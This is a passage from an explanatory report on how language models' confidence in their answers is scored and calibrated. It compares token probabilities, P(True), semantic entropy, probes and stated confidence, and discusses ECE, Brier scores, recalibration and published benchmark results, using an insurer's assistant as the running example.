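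The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They held each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and its probability. Most of the effect came from the instruction, probably because a model given only the question tends to begin with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable.

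Changing the prompt also affected the ranking. Average AUROC was 0.57 when token scores were computed after the bare question and 0.76 when they were computed after the original prompt. A company should therefore compute token scores with the same prompt that generates its customers' answers, and choose a new threshold whenever it edits that prompt.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

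Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and researchers usually call it P(True). The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calculates the score by dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the model assigns 0.63 to "True", 0.07 to "False" and the remaining 0.30 to other tokens, the score is 0.63/0.70 = 0.90. The division keeps the score from falling just because the model might have started its reply with another word, such as "Yes" or "The".

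P(True) usually requires one extra call, in which the model reads the question and the answer and writes a single token. The method needs the probabilities of only two tokens. When a service doesn't provide them, developers can ask several times and count how often the reply is "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also describes this variant. Yang and colleagues leave out the answer and ask whether the model can answer the question correctly, which gives a question-level score.

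A weakness of this method is that the same model writes the answer and judges it. If the model has learned a wrong fact, or its prompt contains an outdated clause, it will probably judge the error to be correct. The scores can also be too low. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for the probability that its own answers to trivia questions were true, it gave an average of 0.78, but 91% of the answers were right.

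### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing often gives different answers on different runs, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. Sampling methods turn this variation into a confidence score. In the simplest version, the system answers the same question several times and scores each answer by the share of runs that produced it. If six of ten runs give a deductible of $500, three give $250 and one gives $1,000, then "$500" scores 0.6 and "$1,000" scores 0.1.

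Counting identical texts would understate agreement, because "Your deductible is $500" and "You pay the first $500 yourself" mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) solved this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. They called this measure semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues brought the method to a wider audience with a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*.

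A second model or a classifier groups the answers by checking pairs of them for entailment. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. "Your deductible is $500 and burst pipes are covered" entails "Your deductible is $500", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, so they fall into different groups.

The system then computes the entropy of the groups. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

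H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For the groups of six, three and one, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so the six answers of $500 and the single answer of $1,000 all get the same 0.90.

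Suppose the search returns an outdated document, and all ten answers give the same wrong deductible, $250. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten were correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* converts entropy into a confidence score that equals 1 when the entropy is 0, so the ten wrong answers would get full confidence. Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, even with a thousand samples.

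Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the questions. For consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which was worse than guessing in most cases. Consistent errors have almost no entropy, while right answers sometimes vary a little, so these errors can look more trustworthy than right answers.

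Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. A greater share of the larger models' errors is therefore the kind that sampling misses. They tested open models from 2024, but newer models can have the same problem. Meyer and colleagues compared each wrong answer from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with three extra samples. All three samples repeated the error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. Some of these errors might have varied with more samples.

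Sampling can also give low scores to good answers. If a customer asks for an example of a document that proves the date of the damage, "a plumber's invoice" and "a dated photograph" may both be right, but they count as disagreement.

The results also depend on temperature. Lowering it to 0.5 makes the most probable deductible even more common, and the expected entropy falls from 0.90 to about 0.59 nats without any change in the model. Matta and colleagues point out that sampling methods assume an answer's frequency equals the model's degree of belief in it, and that papers seldom state this assumption.

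Sampling requires access only to the model's text output, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, not counting any comparison of their meanings.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model turns text into token probabilities, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns some of these activations into a confidence score. To train one, developers run the model on questions with known answers and mark each response as right or wrong. They record the activations at a chosen point in the text and fit the classifier to predict from them whether the response was right.

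What a probe can predict depends on where in the text it reads the model's activations. Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a probe that reads them at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It can estimate whether the model is likely to know the answer, but it gives every answer to that question the same score. A later probe, SAPLMA, reads activations at the end of the answer. When Xia and colleagues tested both, SAPLMA ranked answers better, with an average AUROC of 0.75 against 0.68 on science questions and 0.88 against 0.82 on questions about a wide range of named people, places and works.

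A probe takes very little compute at run time. Yang and colleagues report that theirs takes less than generating one token. The main difficulties are getting access to the activations, which only the model's developer or someone running an open model can read, and labelling thousands of answers.

The labels seem to be necessary. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the best probes with labels reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 on three small models. Measures that used the activations without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62.

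A probe may also learn patterns specific to its training questions. On consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they didn't, so an insurer would be unwise to rely on a probe trained only on trivia questions.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is a score that the model itself writes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and a proposed answer, and asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Other prompts ask for the answer and the number together. The method works with any model and adds only a few tokens, which makes it the easiest option for a company that rents the model it uses.

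Nothing forces a model's stated confidence scores to behave like probabilities. Matta and colleagues had an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters answer 1,500 hard factual questions 16 times each and state its confidence in every answer. Only one of the different answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should add up to 1. On average, the stated scores added up to about 6, because the model had expressed near-certainty about several contradictory answers.

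Kim and Kang found another problem when they gave models answers to rate. The models gave correct answers only 0.06 more confidence, on average, than plausible wrong answers to the same questions. In 46% of pairs the two scores were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer scored higher. When a trivia answer had several accepted forms, the standard form got 0.11 more than the first alternative on the list, a larger gap than the one between correct and wrong answers. Models also rated their own wrong answers slightly above other models' wrong answers, although the prompts did not reveal who had written them.

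Larger or newer models may do much better. In Meyer and colleagues' test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. The test used 99 trivia questions and each model made fewer than ten errors, so the true values could easily be lower.

### A separate scoring model

The methods described so far rely on the model that wrote the answer, so they can share its blind spots. The table shows how much this matters in Tan and colleagues' experiments, giving the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions. They trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

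| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Every method does worse on consistent errors. For the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second language model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This helps because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

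In one test, the second model's probe did better by itself (0.87) than the probe on the model that had written the answers (0.83). The second model was about ten times the size of the first, though in other tests even a model with 3 billion parameters improved the combined score. Because the second model needs only the question and the answer, a company could use an open model to score the output of a closed one. The company would still need labelled answers and would have to run a second model for every question. A second model given the same outdated clause could also make the same mistake.

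A smaller scorer can be just a classifier trained on questions, answers and marks. Xia and colleagues tested one, and its AUROC was 0.60 on the science questions and 0.78 on the questions about people, places and works, both lower than SAPLMA's.

For open models, the scorer can also be the base model from which the developers made the assistant. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) passes the assistant's answer through the base model and averages the token probabilities that the base model gives it. This needs no labels, and it helps because post-training tends to make token probabilities overconfident. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points with the assistant's own probabilities and 3 with the base model's. On questions that people had typed into Google, the gap fell from 45 points to 25, which is still large. To save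 computation, another version learns to convert the assistant's activations into those of the base model instead of running the base model each time. It did nearly as well.

### Which method works best

Published comparisons disagree about which method ranks answers best. In Matta and colleagues' experiment, agreement among samples ranked answers far better (AUROC 0.83) than P(True) (0.60) or stated confidence (0.56). In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, agreement was the weakest method for both models (0.77 and 0.79).

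The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain much of this. Matta and colleagues used one open model, hard questions and 16 samples, and the model's stated scores clustered near 1. Meyer and colleagues used commercial models, easier questions and three extra samples. With three samples, agreement can take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many answers tie.

Whether token probabilities rank answers better than stated confidence does can also depend on the prompt used to obtain the probabilities. This was the case in 8 of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the differences were too large to be noise.

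Yang and colleagues' comparison is more systematic, though it concerns question-level scores. It covers three models and seven datasets, and the researchers estimated the success rate for each question from 100 sampled answers. The table shows the mean squared difference between score and success rate on trivia questions, so lower is better. "Adjusted" means the researchers used labelled examples to map the raw scores to more accurate values.

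| Score | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| P(True) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| P(True), adjusted | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Probe | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Without adjustment, the text-based methods are unpredictable. Stated confidence is useful for gpt-oss-20b but no better than random numbers for Olmo-3-7B, and P(True) is worse than random for Qwen3-8B. The probe looks much better, but it was trained on labelled examples, so it is fairer to compare it with the adjusted scores. Against those, the probe's lead shrinks, and stated confidence beats it for gpt-oss-20b. On harder factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an error of 0.47 before adjustment and 0.03 after, compared with 0.31 for random numbers.

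Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on 11 models and also found that no method was best overall. An insurer should probably start with a probe if it can run an open model, and with stated confidence if it can't. Either way, it needs at least a few hundred of its own answers that someone has checked and marked to find out whether the score works.

### What happens when someone rewords the question

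Two customers may ask about the same deductible in different words, and the confidence score should be the same for both. Matta and colleagues tested this with 1,500 facts, asking about each in two ways. The score from 16 samples differed by 0.16 on average between the two wordings, so a typical answer might score 0.82 under one and 0.66 under the other. With a threshold of 0.7, the customer's phrasing would decide whether that answer passed.

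Some of that change is sampling noise. With 16 samples, a score whose true value is 0.5 moves by about 0.14 between two runs of the same question. But sampling noise shrinks with more samples, and Matta and colleagues report that, across six models, the changes grew as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16.

Stated confidence changed by just 0.03 under the same rewording, but this stability is not an advantage. This model's stated scores were nearly always close to 1, and a score that never changes is useless for finding errors.

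Rewording a question usually has a small effect on overall accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of questions correctly in their original wording and 73.7% after paraphrasing. Individual answers can still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so some of the change in confidence scores may be justified.

The wording of the request for confidence also affects the score. Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and asked for the confidence in different ways, for instance as the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At those rates, editing one sentence of the prompt would change 40 to 90 of the insurer's 1,000 decisions.

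Xia and colleagues varied only the instruction given with each question, such as "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question". Most scores hardly changed, with a typical standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.07 across ten instructions, but many also hardly changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On the science questions, a change of meaning shifted stated confidence by only 0.03 more than a change of wording did, and shifted P(True) by 0.18 more. A score that behaves like stated confidence would be nearly the same for a deductible of $250 as for one of $500.

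## Calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong

A good confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination, and a score can have either one without the other. Calibration means that the scores match the observed share of right answers, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.80 are right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

Take the 980 permitted answers that the insurer's assistant delivered after filtering, of which 830 were right and 150 wrong. Three imaginary scorers rate them:

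| Answers | Right | Share right | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 570 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.847 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 200 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.847 | 0.95 |
| 130 | 60 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.847 | 0.90 |

### Defining and plotting calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

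P(answer is right | score = p) = p.

Calibration applies to groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking a score of 0.80 requires many answers with that score.

Scorer A is calibrated because the share of right answers matches its score in all three groups. Scorer B is also calibrated, but it gives every answer the same score, the assistant's overall accuracy (830/980 = 0.847), so its score is useless for choosing among answers. Scorer C ranks the answers in the same order as A but is overconfident about all of them.

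A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the score. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident scorer's points lie below it. C's points fall further below the diagonal as its score drops, from a gap of 0.04 at a score of 0.99 to 0.44 at 0.90. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may involve only a few answers.

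Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap that Liu and colleagues measured for guard models, condenses the diagram into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins, such as all scores from 0.8 to 0.9, and compute

ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right in the bin − average score in the bin|.

With one bin for each of C's three values, this gives (600 × 0.04 + 250 × 0.15 + 130 × 0.44)/980, or about 0.12. For A and B it is zero, apart from rounding.

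B's perfect result shows a weakness of ECE. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a scorer can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting the overall accuracy every time. When accuracy is high, even a rough estimate of it will do. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence then produces a deceptively low ECE. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.99, its ECE is only 0.02, even though all its errors also score 0.99.

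### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer with a confidence score of 0.90 adds 0.81 to the sum of squared differences, and a right one adds 0.01.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a standard result that splits the Brier score into two parts:

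Brier score = average squared calibration gap + average of s(1 − s),

where s is the share of right answers among those with the same score. The calibration gap is the difference between s and the score. The other part depends only on how the scorer groups the answers, and it is small when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. It therefore measures discrimination.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
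| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration part | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Discrimination part | 0.103 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| Brier score | 0.103 | 0.130 | 0.135 |

C has a higher (worse) Brier score than B, even though B gives every answer the same confidence. C separates right answers from wrong ones better, which lowers its score by 0.027, but its overconfidence raises the score by 0.032.

### Why some rules reward truthful scores

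The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a scorer gets the best expected result by reporting its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the scorer reports p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence p, so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while reporting 1 gives 0.20.

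Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggerated confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between score and outcome, without squaring, a model that is right 80% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for reporting 0.8, but only 0.20 for claiming certainty. Training with that penalty would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

The logarithmic score is another proper rule, defined as −ln of the probability that the scorer gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a wrong answer with a confidence score of exactly 1 receives an infinite penalty. Both rules rank the three scorers in the same order here, with logarithmic scores of 0.34 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.48 for C.

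Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. If a confidence scorer can separate answers with a 95% chance of being right from answers with a 46% chance, its ECE is no worse when it reports the average chance for all of them.

### Measuring discrimination alone

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers that score at or above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for each threshold. For scorer A, 69% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones score at least 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the shares are 93% and 53%, and at 0.46 both are 100%. The area under scorer A's curve is 0.79.

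C also has an AUROC of 0.79, because it puts the answers in the same order. B has 0.5, because ties count as half.

The insurer might well find AUROC at least as useful as calibration, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment because it doesn't show whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. If the claims specialist has time to check 130 answers, checking C's lowest-scoring ones would cover 70 of the 150 errors. B's scores offer no basis for choosing, and 130 random answers would contain about 20 errors. C's misleading scores are also much easier to fix than B's inability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

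*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that several families of language models, like scorer C, were good at ranking right answers above wrong ones but had a high ECE. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 models, most of them small, on judging their own work. Their average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the judgement was correct than when it was wrong. The corresponding difference between right and wrong answers is 0.21 for scorer A and zero for scorer B. Unlike B, these models were also badly calibrated. Even among the cases with the most reliable grading, 38% of the judgements with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

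### Repairing the scores after training

Developers can often correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the model. They collect the model's answers to questions it wasn't trained on, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a formula that turns the old scores into better-calibrated ones.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, T:

new score = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

This is the same formula that controls randomness in sampling, but here it changes only the reported score, not the text. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. For scorer C, a T of 1.94 gives the best logarithmic score and turns 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.91, 0.82 and 0.76. C's ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.07 and its Brier score from 0.135 to 0.115. C now has a better Brier score than B but is still worse calibrated, so a lower Brier score doesn't prove better calibration.

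No value of T can fully repair C, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5 and the lowest group's score would have to fall from 0.90 to 0.46.

Platt scaling adds a second number, which can shift all the scores up or down. It first converts the score to log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and then computes

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

For C, the best fit is a = 1.24 and b = −2.58. The scores become 0.96, 0.74 and 0.54, the ECE falls to 0.03, and the Brier score is 0.104, almost as good as A's.

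Histogram binning replaces the scores in each bin with the observed share of right answers, which would turn C into A. But each share is only an estimate, and with 130 answers, an observed 46% could easily be 9 percentage points too high or too low. An insurer with fewer marked answers would have more reason to prefer a formula with one or two numbers.

Guo and colleagues tested such repairs on image and document classifiers. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters raised the same classifier's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the examples used to set them.

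Neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can improve scorer B's discrimination. Both formulas give equal outputs for equal inputs, so B would still give every answer the same score. They also leave C's AUROC at 0.79 because they keep its answers in the same order. Better discrimination requires new information about the answers.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for a subgroup

Scorer A gives 0.80 to 250 answers, and 200 of them are right, so A is calibrated overall. Suppose that 150 of these answers concern home insurance, with 135 right, and 100 concern travel insurance, with 65 right. The score should then be 0.90 for home insurance and 0.65 for travel insurance, but the two errors cancel out in the average. Detommaso and colleagues give a similar example, in which a calibrated score is too low for questions about state capitals and too high for academic citations.

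Multicalibration asks for calibration within every group on a list:

P(answer is right | score = p and answer is in group g) = p, for every p and every g.

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) observes that developers can calibrate each group separately if the groups don't overlap. But groups usually overlap. An answer may concern both travel insurance and a new customer, so a correction for one group can worsen calibration for the other. To handle this, one algorithm that Detommaso and colleagues describe repeatedly finds the combination of group and score with the largest calibration gap, giving more weight to combinations with more answers, and shifts those scores by the size of the gap. It stops when all the remaining gaps are small.

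In the example, the repair replaces 0.80 with 0.90 for home insurance and 0.65 for travel insurance. This also improves discrimination, and A's Brier score falls from 0.103 to 0.099. The method would improve even B, because B wasn't using the topic of the question.

The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so someone has to choose them beforehand. Detommaso and colleagues formed theirs by clustering similar prompts and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Listing more groups doesn't always help, because some combinations of group and score then contain so few marked answers that the corrections start to reflect random variation.

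### How the choice of bins changes the result

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a scorer gives 100 answers a score of 0.92 and all of them are right, then gives another 100 a score of 0.98 and 90 of them are right. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.95, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.08.

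Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because they make a calibrated scorer look bad. If its scores all lie very close to 0.80 and every bin holds a single answer, the gap is 0.2 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, so the ECE averages 0.32. With ten answers in each bin it averages about 0.10, and with a hundred about 0.03. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, this bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It mentions a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers. For 980 answers, the cube root is about ten.

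The choice of bins can have a large effect on expected calibration error (ECE) in practice. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 10, 15 and 20 bins of equal width, it was 0.082, 0.095 and 0.102. With ten bins that each held about the same number of answers, it was 0.051. The model's answers and confidence scores were the same every time. Across three tests, 85% of GPT-5.2's answers had one of just three confidence values, so moving a bin's edge slightly could put many answers in a different bin.

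Some methods make the choice of bins less arbitrary. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier that learns from the scores how likely an answer is to be right, although errors in the classifier can bias the result. An ECE is hard to interpret without a description of the bins, and small differences between two published figures probably mean little.

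### How grading errors change the result

Every measure of calibration relies on someone marking the answers correctly. Suppose the insurer uses a language model as the judge, and it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If a is the chance that it passes a wrong answer and b the chance that it passes a right one, then

measured share right = a + (b − a) × true share right.

For scorer A's three groups, the measured shares are 91%, 78% and 49% instead of 95%, 80% and 46%. A perfectly calibrated scorer now appears to have an ECE of about 0.035. Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that neither marking more answers nor taking a majority vote among several graders generally removes this bias.

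If the insurer knows a and b, it can reverse the formula. For A's top group, this gives (0.9075 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.95. To estimate the two rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) has people mark a sample of the answers the judge marked. Hanada and Futami can estimate them without any reliable marks, from the pattern of agreement among three or more graders. But their method assumes that the graders err independently and that their error rates don't depend on the score. Language models used as judges could easily violate both assumptions, for example if they all mark the same confident fabrication as correct.

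Recalibrating a confidence score with unreliable marks can make its calibration worse. Hanada and Futami simulated unreliable graders for four datasets of the kind that banks and public agencies use. Platt scaling fitted to the uncorrected marks made calibration worse on all four. On data about people's incomes, the ECE rose from 6.6% to 12.3%, whereas with corrected marks it fell to 2.4%. In another experiment, which used photographs that people had sometimes mislabelled, recalibrating to those people's labels cut the apparent ECE from 2.8% to 0.5% but increased the error measured against the reference labels. A company that checked the result against the same people's labels would have wrongly concluded that recalibration had worked.

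Grading errors also affect comparisons of how well confidence scores tell right answers from wrong. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) added random noise to the grades and found that the ranking of confidence scores became unstable.

### Accuracy and new questions

Calibration doesn't make a system accurate. An assistant that answers 30% of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated. If the insurer fixes scorer C's calibration, the 150 wrong answers will still be wrong, and the lower scores will help customers only if someone acts on them.

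A scorer can also lose its calibration when the questions change. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to repair calibration come from the same distribution as later examples. In the subgroup example, travel insurance accounts for 40% of the answers that scorer A rates at 0.80. If holidaymakers raise that share to 80% in July, only 70% of those answers will be right (0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 90%), although neither the assistant nor the scorer has changed. Separate scores of 0.65 for travel insurance and 0.90 for the other topic would remain calibrated, but they too would fail if the insurer changed its travel policies and the search kept returning the old ones.

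As with the guard models, calibration varies between question sets. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 6, 10 and 14 percentage points on three question sets, measured at the confidence value it gave most often. Developers often publish no calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

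## Overconfidence in current models and training against it

Since developers rarely publish calibration figures, most of the evidence on overconfidence comes from outside researchers. They ask a model many questions, have it state its confidence in each answer, and subtract the share of correct answers from the average confidence. In most of these tests the model is overconfident, but the gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

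### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

The gap varied between question sets. Models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where 58.6% of answers were right. They also tended to be overconfident when judging whether a given answer was a hallucination. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident. With more logic puzzles, the overall gap would have been larger than 9 points.

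These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables supply the true probability. If the model guesses 84 for a man who has reached 60, with a margin of five years, the true probability is the share of such men who die between 79 and 89.

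With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the chance of being right rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. As a result, it is too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high.

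The models differed greatly in their average results on LifeEval:

| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 |

The last three are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The five reasoning models in the study had almost no overconfidence on average, while the other six were overconfident by about 14 points. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty.

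LifeEval probably overstates how well calibrated the reasoning models are, though. The prompt contains the margin, so a model can tell how hard each question is, and the life tables may have been in its training data. A customer's question about water damage doesn't include such a hint. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

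### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that developers can't train on them. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are exact calculations, and a third group asks for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

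Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random and states 25% has an average Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Even a fairly accurate model can do so, since one that is right 70% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.30. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind models from Google's previous generation.

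ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7% right), is not the best calibrated, and give that title to Claude Opus 4.6. But they report the same Brier score, 0.103, for both. The Brier score also depends on discrimination, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so it wasn't well calibrated in the strict sense. The five models below the random baseline are better evidence that accuracy and good confidence scores can come apart.

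More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right, but one person is a weak basis for comparison.

Some of the ranking has little to do with confidence. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often refused to give a word from a book, mostly for copyright reasons. The researchers replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which scores worse than a good answer but better than a confident error. The questions meant to be unknowable could also sometimes be guessed. The stronger models stated 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, perhaps because the correct option was often the most plausible one.

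### Disagreements and gaps in the evidence

The studies disagree about whether good recent models are overconfident. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in ConfidenceBench, while Dai and Wang found GPT-5.2 overconfident by 6 to 14 points on three question sets. The hard-easy effect, in which the same model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, could explain part of this difference. An insurer can't tell from published averages whether a model will be overconfident on the insurer's own questions, which may be easier or harder than those tested.

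Neither of the two larger studies covers models released later in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5. Meyer and colleagues did test Claude Sonnet 5, but on only 99 trivia questions. They also warn that updates to a commercial model can change its calibration, so a figure holds only for the version tested.

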